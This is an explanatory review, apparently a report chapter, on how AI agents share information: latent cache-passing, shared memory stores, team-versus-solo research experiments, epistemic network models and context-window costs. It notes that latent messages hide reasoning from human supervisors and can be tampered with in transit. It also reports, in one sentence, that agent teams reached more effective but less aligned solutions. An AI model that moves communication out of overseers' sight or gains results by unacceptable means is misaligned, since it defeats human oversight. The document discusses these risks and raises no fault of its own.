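Language models can already connect in a simpler way, called latent communication, in which one model passes another some of its internal numbers, often its key-value cache, instead of or alongside a written message. A written message contains only what the sender selected, but a receiver with the full cache can use attention to pick out whatever turns out to be relevant. This addresses part of the economist's problem. A full transcript would too, but the receiver would have to process it from the beginning.

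The leading example is LatentMAS, in which several copies of a model take roles such as planner, critic and refiner. *SkillMem* (2026) describes how it works. The planner reads the question and thinks for a number of steps by feeding its internal state back in where the next token would normally go, without generating any words. It then passes its whole cache to the critic, which continues from that point. Only the last agent produces text. LatentMAS needs no extra training because copies of one model have caches with the same layout and meaning.

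Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect different models to each other. They first tested whether the cache entries for a text can hold more than the text itself. They had a model process some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' cache entries and kept only the question's. The model still answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept their entries. Most of the examples' benefit was therefore preserved in the question's entries.

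In the main method, both models read the same question. A small trained network called a fuser compares their caches layer by layer and adds a correction to the receiver's cache. A gate in each layer switches the correction on or off. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples without changing either model. In most tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 600 million weights. The table gives its average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The partner, where there was one, was the similarly small Qwen2.5-0.5B.

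| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver after further training, with no partner | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a written analysis from the partner | 42.6% |
| Receiver fused with a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver fused with the partner | 48.0% |

Fusion beat text by more than five percentage points with one partner, and by about four and three points with two others. The receiver gained 11 points with the first partner, but it gained 9.5 when paired with a copy of itself, which added no new knowledge. The partner's different knowledge therefore accounts for only 1.5 points. Some of the gain seems to come from the fuser's training and from processing the question twice. The comparison with text is also uneven, since nobody trained the receiver to use written advice well.

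Fusion is faster than the text method because the partner does not have to write out a message. On one test, the text method took 1.6 seconds per question, including 1.3 seconds for the partner to write 80 tokens one after another. The fuser replaced that step with 0.09 seconds of calculation, which cut the total to under half a second. Across the three partners, fusion was 3.5, 1.5 and 14.4 times as fast as text. The 14.4 figure came from a partner that did not follow its instructions and wrote far too much.

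*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) has three AI agents debate a maths problem over two rounds. After each round, a trained network breaks the agents' internal states into separate factors and estimates which agents share each one. If two agents were choosing a form of transport, for example, the network might find that both were considering speed but only one was considering luggage. Each agent then receives only the factors relevant to it, as artificial tokens placed before its text.

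With the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3, accuracy on a set of maths problems was 43.6% for a single answer, 75.8% for agents trained to debate, and 93.0% for agents that shared thoughts. The advantage over trained debaters was usually smaller than this, and on one test an eight-billion-weight Llama model did slightly worse with shared thoughts than with trained debate. Sending 16 artificial tokens was hardly better than sending one, so although the method may well help, the size of the message doesn't seem to be the reason.

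### Newer results and the cost of sending a cache

The 2026 methods have used somewhat larger models and harder tests. *J-Comm* (2026) beat text on all seven of its benchmarks while generating between 19% and 75% fewer text tokens. It gained less than two points on two sets of school-level and competition maths problems, where text already scored above 93%. Its largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where it scored 54.5% and text scored 46.0%. That test has only 198 questions, so the difference is 17 questions. In a simulated household, communication helped a great deal, but the choice of channel made little difference. The receiver alone completed 49.3% of tasks, compared with 61.4% when agents communicated by text and 62.9% when they used *J-Comm*'s method.

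*StateBridge* (2026) used three sizes of Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion weights, and a model from another family. Its average scores were 2.4 to 2.9 points higher than the best alternative, which was either a single model, models communicating in text, or LatentMAS. It did slightly worse on simple maths problems with the Qwen models, perhaps because the internal message disrupted the format of their answers.

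Caches take a lot of bandwidth to move. In the model described earlier, each token takes up a third of a megabyte. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) explains that in the basic design, each agent passes on everything it received plus its own states. If four agents in a chain each add 2,000 tokens, the final message holds 8,000 tokens and takes up 2.6 gigabytes, while the same content as text would fit in about 32 kilobytes. A fast link inside a data centre can carry the cache in a fraction of a second, but agents on different continents would do better to send the text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of methods for latent communication, gives transport overhead as the main limitation of both LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache.

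Agents can often leave out most of the cache. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the 10% to 20% of positions that attract the most attention, which would reduce the 2.6 gigabytes to between 260 and 520 megabytes. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the context an agent inherited but only some of the states the agent has added. Performance on six benchmarks stayed close to that of the full cache, which suggests that much of a full cache is of no use to the receiver.

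### Whether the receiver uses the message

A team of agents may do better after exchanging internal states for reasons unrelated to their content, such as the extra computation or the presence of any reasonable set of numbers in front of the question. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, test this by replacing the latent message just before it reaches the receiver. For example, if an agent solves a geometry problem just as well when it gets another agent's internal states from a different problem, the content of the message did not help. From such comparisons on two Qwen3 models, they concluded that a team's overall accuracy can't show how a latent message affects the receiver.

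*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) audits LatentMAS in a similar way. On tasks that the receiver could solve alone, it detected no benefit from the content specific to each example. It also explains a misleading comparison in the original work, where accuracy on a set of maths problems fell to 85.5% when text replaced the cache. The developers had cut that text to its last 128 tokens, and accuracy with the complete text was 92.3%. The audit doesn't rule out a benefit on harder tasks, where the receiver needs information that only the sender has. Research often involves such tasks, and tests in which every agent sees the whole question don't represent them well.

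### Different models and unreadable messages

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) distinguishes copies of one model, which can use each other's caches directly, from different models, which generally need a trained translator. Bostrom made the same distinction about digital minds. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiving model's cache with a translation of its partner's, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, worse than guessing among four answers. The receiver evidently needed to process the question itself, because adding the translation to its existing cache raised accuracy to 44.9%. The gates raised it further, to 48.0%.

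Copies of a model that differ slightly after further training may still be able to share caches without a translator. Fu and colleagues mention a system called DroidSpeak that reuses caches between such copies. Connecting unrelated models requires more training for each new partner. Fu and colleagues regard connecting large numbers of models as an unsolved problem, and they warn that a much weaker model can mislead a stronger one that receives its caches or text.

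Latent messages are also harder for people to read. A supervisor who wants to know why a team of agents chose a dangerous experiment can search its written messages for the decision. A cache is a list of millions of numbers, and any translation into words may omit the part that mattered. An agent can write one thing and act for another reason, but a person can at least check the text against what happened next. Fu and colleagues suggest that the absence of readable text could improve privacy by exposing less of the content to outsiders, but it would also hide content from the people responsible for the agents. Someone might also alter a cache on its way between agents, and *KVMARK* proposes a hidden mark that breaks if this happens.

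### Shared memory stores

A shared memory store is an external store that many agents can read and add to. It is slower to use than a cache, but its contents are text, so people can inspect it and unrelated models can share it.

Designers have to decide what a system keeps from each experience, and most systems extract a lesson and discard the rest. ExpeL, for instance, derives general rules from records of an agent's attempts at various tasks. It also keeps records of successful attempts, but mainly as examples. Yamanaka and colleagues object that whoever extracts the lesson is thinking about the current task. They compare this with a famous experiment in which rats wandered through a maze when they wanted neither food nor water, and could still find both later. Rats that had remembered only what was useful at the time would have had to search again.

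Yamanaka and colleagues prefer to store the complete experience and extract information from it when a new task comes up. Suppose an agent measures how fast a compound dissolves and also records that the solution turned blue. A summary about dissolving would probably leave out the colour, but a full record would keep it for an agent looking for a dye two years later.

Searching the raw records is harder than storing them. An agent that processes a million tokens a day produces about four megabytes of text, so a thousand such agents would produce about one and a half terabytes in a year, which fits on a portable drive. Storing their caches as well would take some 80,000 times as much space. Finding the remark about the colour would mean searching 365 billion tokens, and Yamanaka and colleagues acknowledge that searching raw records is difficult and slows responses.

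Replaying a single experience can also mislead. Suppose a catalyst works in seven attempts out of ten. If the most similar earlier attempt an agent finds is a failure, it may drop a good catalyst. If it finds one success and one failure, a language model might follow either. Yamanaka and colleagues propose gathering all the relevant attempts and working out the pattern, here a success rate of 70%. Ten agents with a shared store could collect this evidence faster by making one attempt each, whereas an agent working alone might need weeks to make all ten.

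Existing shared stores differ in who decides what is useful. RoboOS-Next keeps a common record of the surroundings, past events and each robot's abilities, which a central controller uses to coordinate robots on a joint task. MemOS lets institutions publish packages of knowledge and subscribe to one another's. Memory Sharing collects pairs of questions and answers from many agents and keeps those that score above a fixed threshold. Yamanaka and colleagues think a single scoring rule is a mistake, because an answer that is useless for one task may be useful for another. Any shared store can also spread an error to every agent that reads it, until someone finds and deletes the faulty entry.

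### Learning to act from another agent's record

Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of one agent's experience may not teach another what to do. Suppose an experienced agent chooses between two bottles of reagent by checking the expiry dates, but its log lists only which bottle it used and that the reaction worked. A second agent trained on many such logs would learn that the chosen bottle is always fresh. When it has to choose, it would pick a bottle at random and then become confident that this bottle is fresh, because the chosen bottle always was in the logs.

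Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this kind of error in 2021. The experienced agent's choice was evidence about the dates because the dates caused it, but they did not influence the second agent's choice, which therefore gives no evidence about them. To avoid the error, a learner has to treat its own actions as interventions (changes it makes to the world) and update its beliefs only on what happens afterwards. The second agent may also need to see what the first one saw, ask it for advice, or try the task and learn from the results.

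Gradient averaging does not remove this problem, since copies that learn from incomplete logs will all learn the same error. Latent communication might help if the expiry date was still in the first agent's context, because the agent's cache could contain the date even if its log did not. A written note giving the reason for the choice would also work and would take far fewer resources.

### The channels that agents use today

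Today's agent systems communicate mostly through text. In the systems Fu and colleagues describe, including MetaGPT and Chain-of-Agents, one model writes a message and the next reads it. Companies have also built common standards around text, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) for connecting models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) for messages between agents. Research agents can therefore share written plans, code, tables of results and notes, and a person can open any of these.

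A laboratory that builds its agents on a commercial model usually has to pass information between them as text, because the company normally keeps the weights and caches to itself. The companies can use the other channels internally. Gradient averaging is a routine part of training. Operators also reuse caches when many requests begin with the same document, so that each instance doesn't have to process it again. This saves computing time, but it gives the other instances no information they would not have got by reading the document themselves.

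## Do AI agents that share findings do better research than agents that work apart?

Several AI agents can outperform one without sharing anything, because more attempts give more chances of a good result. To measure what sharing adds, an experimenter has to compare a group of agents that communicate with an equally large group that don't, give both groups the same resources, and take the best result from each. Few studies do all of this. In those that come close, sharing helps a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others.

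### Controlled comparisons

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same problem and a shared folder, with no agent in charge. Each agent had to claim an approach that no other agent had taken and post its findings, with evidence, to a common log. It could adopt another agent's approach only if that approach was clearly doing better. They compared these agents with independent agents that used the same model and had the same resources per agent.

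One test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked independently, at least one finished the game 2.2% of the time. Five copies that communicated finished it 8.0% of the time, a rate that would have taken 33 independent agents to match. Three communicating agents did as well as 13 independent ones.

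The five-agent teams succeeded in only four of the 25 games, and most of the others were too hard for the model, whether agents worked alone or in teams. In one of the four, agents working alone failed in all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. Communication raised the furthest level reached in 18 games and lowered it slightly in seven.

The teams that communicated also produced nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. But matching the teams' success rate would have taken more independent agents, which together would have used about four to five times as many tokens as the teams did. With less than about 400,000 output tokens per agent, however, the independent agents did better.

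Park and colleagues found similar gains on two tasks closer to research. In one, agents had to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or more. The best team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. In the other, a packing puzzle, a team of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922 and the best agent working alone scored 0.893. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computing tasks, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Park and colleagues think this is because the agents had no reliable way to tell which partial solution was better. In the games and puzzles, agents could use a score to decide whose work to build on.

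Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, tested sharing by removing it from a working system of nine agents that propose, criticise and run computational experiments. The agents share a log of results, the best program so far, a list of dead ends and a forum. The table compares the full system with a version in which agents could not comment on one another's work, and with agents that shared nothing. All three had the same total computing budget.

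| Task | Measure | Nothing shared | Record shared, no comments | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which molecules block a heart channel | Accuracy score, where 0.5 is chance | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Detecting communication between cells | Odds ratio | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | Correlation with measurements | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
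| Training a small language model | Prediction error, lower is better | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

Agents with full sharing did best on every task, but by very different margins. On two tasks, agents that shared a record without comments did worse than agents that shared nothing. Seeing the best program so far may have led them to try similar ones, without criticism to prompt other approaches. Because the differences were so irregular, they could also be partly due to chance.

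A third comparison found that sharing had mixed effects. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents that could see one another's candidate programs and scores with four that could not. When both groups had spent the same amount, the sharing agents led by 13% on one puzzle and were slightly behind on a programming contest problem. Progress then slowed for the sharing agents, as it did for most of the others.

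### Which tasks suit a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly when a team of agents does better than one agent with the same total budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks. The table shows how three kinds of team performed on four of the six, relative to a single agent.

| Task | Agents apart | Agents that message one another | Agents under a coordinator |
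|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides well because several agents can search different sources at once, but the Minecraft tasks are hard to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to make the wall. Each agent had only part of the team's budget and used much of it on messages.

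In all four rows, agents that messaged one another did better than agents that worked apart. This comparison exaggerates the value of sharing, because Kim and colleagues joined the separate agents' answers without checking which was best. Park and colleagues credited their independent agents with the best result any of them achieved, which is a fairer test when the task provides a score.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. On software repairs, where most of the models exceeded 45% alone, every kind of team did between 2% and 15% worse than a single agent. The models dated from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models will exceed 45% on more tasks, so teams may help less on the same benchmarks, but researchers will also give stronger models harder problems.

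Communication can improve teamwork without improving results. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication reduced coordination more than removing notes or reasoning did, but general progress on the task fell only from 13.8% to 11.6% for one model and rose from 7.3% to 8.3% for the other. Larger teams also have more to coordinate. In the software projects of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

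### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tried teams of agents on its own research problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

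Each agent worked in its own computing environment, posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded versions of its code for the others to use. The agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents had far more working time, though, and could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

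Wen and colleagues don't report a run in which agents worked without sharing, so the result doesn't show how much the forum contributed. Among the ways of sharing they compared, agents did best when every finding was copied into their own workspace, where they could browse it. Agents did worse when they had to search a remote database, because their keyword searches found only what they already knew to look for. Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist had the same difficulty.

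Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a team with and without its forum. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce a small model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1% without it, in a single run each. In a separate test of the literature review, the reference run, which included the review, closed 29.4% of the gap on the same problem. The forum's apparent benefit of 6.2 percentage points is therefore about the same as the 6.1-point difference between the two reference runs.

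Agents also need a reason to share. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that trained versions of a language model over several days. For almost 16 hours, they occasionally read one another's files but left no notes and took no trained models from one another. Then the operator told them that the final result would be based on the team's submission. Within hours they were exchanging ideas and models. From hour 21, every new record came from a model that merged several agents' weights, or from further training of such a model. After hour 84, 28 of the 32 models tested built on work by all four agents. No second team kept working apart, so it isn't clear how much lower the scores would have been without sharing.

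Researchers at Anthropic compared teams of AI agents with individual agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned, so a team may get better results by unacceptable means.

### A proof written by dozens of agents

In one of the largest joint projects so far, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line, so the agents could check every result they took from one another. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but a formal proof has to spell out every step that a human reader would fill in.

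The first attempts failed because the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by Columbia University's DAPLab and its collaborators. Prove2Me divides projects into "missions" that people and AI agents can work on in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). It kept a shared map of the theorems the proof needed and how they depended on one another. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next, and could also search plain-language descriptions of the theorems to avoid proving something twice.

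Prove2Me stored each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so one agent could use a result while another was still proving it. The agents proved 29,500 theorems for the final version in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Even at five tokens a line, that is 65 times as much text as a million-token context window can hold. No agent could have fit the whole proof in its context window, so the agents had to rely on the shared map to keep track of it. People gave only occasional instructions about what to tackle first.

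The project had no comparison group that worked without sharing. The failed first attempts come closest, but those agents also worked as a team, and Prove2Me changed more than what they shared, such as how quickly proofs were checked. The agents also followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so their success is good evidence that agents can divide up an enormous task with a known plan, but weaker evidence about research in which nobody knows where to find the answer.

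### How sharing can mislead a group

When a group communicates well, one unlucky result can lead everyone in it to drop a good idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a problem like the following.

Suppose three doctors can choose between two treatments. The old one cures 50% of patients, and everyone knows it. The new one cures either 60% or 40%, and nobody knows which. In fact it cures 60%. Each doctor has an initial opinion about how likely the new treatment is to be the better one:

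- Doctor A thinks it 65% likely.
- Doctor B thinks it 60% likely.
- Doctor C thinks it 40% likely.

Each doctor uses whichever treatment they think is better, so A and B try the new one on ten patients each, and C keeps to the old one. C's patients give no information about the new treatment.

After seeing results, the doctors update their opinions by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the rule is simple. Each cure multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5:

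new odds = old odds × 1.5^(cures − failures)

By bad luck, A cures only four of ten patients, which multiplies the odds by 1.5⁻², or 0.44. B cures five of ten, which leaves the odds unchanged. If all three doctors see both results, A's confidence falls from 65% to 45%, B's from 60% to 40% and C's from 40% to 23%. All three now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again. Without new evidence to correct the mistake, the group stays with the worse treatment permanently.

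Now suppose B doesn't see A's result. A still gives up, but B stays 60% confident and continues. If B then cures six of ten patients, the average result for this treatment, in each of the next three rounds, B's confidence rises to 94%. When B shares all this evidence, A's confidence rises to 90% and C's to 77%, and all three adopt the better treatment.

A group can get stuck only by abandoning a treatment before learning enough about it. If the new treatment were worse and the doctors wrongly believed in it, they would keep using it and soon see that it was failing.

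Zollman simulated such groups with different patterns of communication. Groups in which every scientist heard from all the others settled on an answer fastest, but were more likely to be wrong than groups in which each scientist heard from only a few. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) illustrates the problem with stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any, and most of the field dropped the idea for about three decades. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that bacteria cause most ulcers. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can also protect a group from giving up too early. But if scientists are stubborn and also hear little from one another, the group may take far too long to agree.

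In reply, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of settings where the problem is hard to learn about, with small groups, two options close in quality, and few results per round. Outside that range, connected groups are about as reliable and reach the answer sooner.

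The doctors' example shows why the amount of data matters. A treatment that cures 60% of patients will cure fewer than half of a group of ten about 17% of the time. In a group of 100, that happens less than 2% of the time. If each doctor had treated 100 patients, they would seldom have been misled and could have shared everything from the start.

Whether Zollman's warning applies to AI agents depends on their task. Agents that compete to shrink a program get an exact measurement of every attempt, so one agent's bad luck has little influence on the rest. Agents that plan drug trials or month-long cell cultures would get a few noisy results at a time, so the warning applies to them.

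### Simulations and experiments with people

The model of the doctors has only two options, whereas most research problems have many possible solutions, and one that looks good may not be the best. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) used a computer simulation to study how groups search for solutions to such problems. Each simulated agent had a solution made up of many parts. It copied a neighbour's solution if that was better, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Well-connected groups improved quickly, then all settled on the same mediocre solution. Groups in which information spread slowly took longer but ended up with better solutions, because their members had explored different possibilities.

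In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people and found the opposite. Participants searched for oil on a map and could see where their network neighbours had drilled and what they had found. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the maps to favour slow ones. One explanation is that Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied a better solution, whereas people choose when to copy and when to keep looking.

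Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found a benefit from limited contact in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*. Their participants combined ingredients to make better and better imaginary medicines. The most advanced ones required combining products from two separate lines of development. Fully connected groups tended to follow whichever line looked better early on. Groups with partial contact more often developed both lines and combined them.

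These results are consistent if the best amount of contact depends on the task. Fast sharing helps when the task is to find one good spot on a map. Some separation helps when the best answer combines ideas that take time to develop and may each look worse than the alternatives at first.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The people in these experiments began with different experiences, but copies of one model begin with the same weights, and even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Errors were more correlated among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

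This weakens one of the main reasons for having a team. Suppose five agents each give a wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a similar lack of variety in ideas. When asked open-ended questions with many good answers, a model tends to repeat itself, and different models tend to give similar answers. Chen and colleagues' research agents also showed little variety. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% were of the type that dominated the published literature, and 95% of those for power seeking were of one type.

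Agents can also reach the same answer in different ways. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), sixteen agents used different strategies to search for new materials, and some took up questions nobody had asked. They still kept arriving at the same group of best candidates. Later calculations supported the choice, with the nine highest scores among 2,344 structures all belonging to materials the agents had reported. But agreement among copies of one model only shows that the result is repeatable with that model. The copies might all share the same blind spot, so the result still needs to be checked with different data or methods.

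Communication can make agents even more alike. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested teams on 11 optimisation problems. The teams were either copies of one model or a mixture of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After agents read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell by 27%, mostly in a single round. Compared with working independently, debate raised scores by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 for copies of one model, but lowered them by 0.078 for mixed teams, which had more variety to lose.

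Reading one another's work did help mixed teams when a mistake was easy to find. In one problem, agents had to choose items for a bag without going over a weight limit. After a debate, mixed teams produced a valid answer in all ten attempts, while copies of one model did so in two of ten. A critic could see that the bag was too heavy and suggest removing something. In another problem, agents had to build a large set of numbers in which no three were evenly spaced. It is difficult to find three numbers that break this rule, and mixed teams failed in all ten attempts, while copies of one model succeeded in six.

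Teams may also fail to follow their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams performed between 6.3% and 41.1% worse than their expert, even when the experimenters told them who the expert was. The agents looked for a compromise between expert and inexpert opinions, and larger teams did this more. Seeking compromise also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

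### Ways to share without losing variety

The simplest remedy is for agents to work separately first and share later. Ann and colleagues tested a method in which agents propose solutions without seeing one another's, and another agent then produces a final answer from all of them. It was the only method in their study that improved on independent work both for copies of one model and for mixed teams, but the gains were tiny, at 0.012 and 0.016. On most problems the final agent copied the best proposal instead of combining ideas, and a program that picked the highest score would have done as well.

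Mixing models seemed to help much more, but nearly all of the gain came from one mathematical problem. In a test on three of the problems, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than copies of one model. On the mathematical problem, GPT-4o gave the same simple answer every time and happened to score well. Without that problem the advantage was 0.014, which could easily be chance. Mixing models is still a sensible precaution, since each of the three models was best at something. But it makes some of the faster ways to share harder to use, because unrelated models can't exchange internal states without a translator.

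Researchers can also give each agent a different starting point. Wen and colleagues assigned each of nine agents a broad research direction and compared them with nine agents that had none. The agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. The agents with directions kept exploring different approaches, improved faster and reached a higher final score. Chen and colleagues gave five agents different starting ideas from human researchers, but those agents did no better, and across ten problems the variety of ideas was unrelated to progress. Their agents used a newer model and could all read a survey of earlier methods before they began, so they may have needed less help to find a good approach.

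Tan and colleagues suggest that agents should periodically forget. Their agents became more cautious as their history grew, at first changing around 100 lines of code at a time and later only a few. Many also stopped trying. On one task, single agents ended 531 turns by declaring that they could get no further, although other agents later found far better solutions. The researchers therefore deleted everything except the best program so far and restarted all the agents from it. With the same budget, a team that both shared and forgot did 10% better on average than independent agents that did neither.

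Most of that gain seems to come from forgetting. In a separate test on the programming contest problem, Tan and colleagues let some stalled agents continue and made others forget. Those that continued gained less than 2%, whether or not they shared. Those that forgot gained an average of 7.0% if they worked independently and 9.2% if they shared, though there were only three runs of each kind and the results varied widely. The independent agents still finished slightly ahead, scoring about 1.05 million against 1.04 million, because they had started from a better program.

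A milder approach is to limit what goes into the shared store. *Learning to Share* (2026) trains a small controller to choose which intermediate results to pass to other teams working on the same question. Teams using it were faster and more accurate than teams that shared no memory. Even a language model acting as a simple filter raised accuracy from 24.8% to 26.8% on a set of research questions and cut the average time from 1,569 seconds to 928. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, Sakana AI, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its agents share conclusions only between rounds of work, and can clear their histories at intervals while keeping the best program.

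Some researchers want agents to share much more. Liu (2026), in *The Second Half of AI for Science*, argues that the speed of science depends on how well knowledge moves between researchers, and that a paper leaves out most of what another AI system would need. Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a package that contains the code, the raw results and every failed attempt. AI systems correctly answered 93.7% of questions about research they received in this form, compared with 72.4% when they received a PDF. Their success rate at reproducing the work rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. Liu also reports that the record of failures helped the next system extend the work faster.

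That seems to conflict with the finding that agents do better once they have forgotten their failures. Both can be true if an agent can look up a failure without having its whole history in view at every step. In Chen and colleagues' system, for example, each agent began every attempt with an empty context and a file that listed what it had already tried and how well it had worked.

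## How much can an AI hold in mind and recall exactly, and does that help it think?

A file of past attempts helps an agent only once the relevant part is in its context window, which holds little and takes a lot of compute to fill. The agent's weights hold far more, but the agent recalls information from them much less reliably.

### The size and cost of a context window

The leading companies now all offer windows of about a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages if, as Anthropic estimates, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of that size for each of the company's four latest models, which can give answers of up to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of which can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens. Yang Liang (2026), writing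 for the Chinese news site DoNews, points out that the input, reasoning and answer must all fit in that window, so a user who fills it with papers leaves the model no room to reason about them or answer.

Most of the memory goes to the key-value cache. Its size follows from the design of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The formula starts with 2 because the model saves both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. For the 80-layer model described earlier, the formula gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. The cache for a million tokens takes up 328 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights of a 70-billion-weight model. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each user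 with a different text needs a separate cache.

Computation grows even faster than the cache, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons per head in every layer that uses full attention, 100 times as many as a text of 100,000 tokens.

Prices reflect some of this. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6.2 Astra when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, but only $0.20 per million to reuse cached tokens. Even at the cached rate, keeping 900,000 tokens in view for an agent's 1,000 steps would cost about $180 for the reuse alone, compared with $20 for 100,000 tokens.

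Developers have found ways to shrink the cache. One mid-sized version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 has 48 layers, eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 256, according to ApX, a site that lists model specifications. If every layer cached every token, a 256,000-token text would need 101 gigabytes. But 40 of the layers use only the last 1,024 tokens and can discard anything older, so they need 0.3 gigabytes in total. The other eight use the whole text and need 16.8 gigabytes, which brings the cache to about 17 gigabytes, a sixth of the full amount.

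The 31-billion-weight version saves more memory in the layers that look back over the whole text. Raschka explains in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that these layers have four key-value heads, where the others have 16, and use the same numbers for both keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, instead stores a compressed row of 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers and reconstructs the keys and values from it. That takes 70,272 bytes per token, or 70 gigabytes for a million tokens.

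Looking back less often may have a drawback. In the 48-layer Gemma model, a sentence from 200 pages earlier can directly affect the newest token in only eight layers.

### Finding a fact and reasoning over a whole text

The simplest test of a long context window is to hide one sentence in a long text and ask a question about it. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 passed such tests more than 99% of the time, even with millions of tokens. But the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so the model only has to match them.

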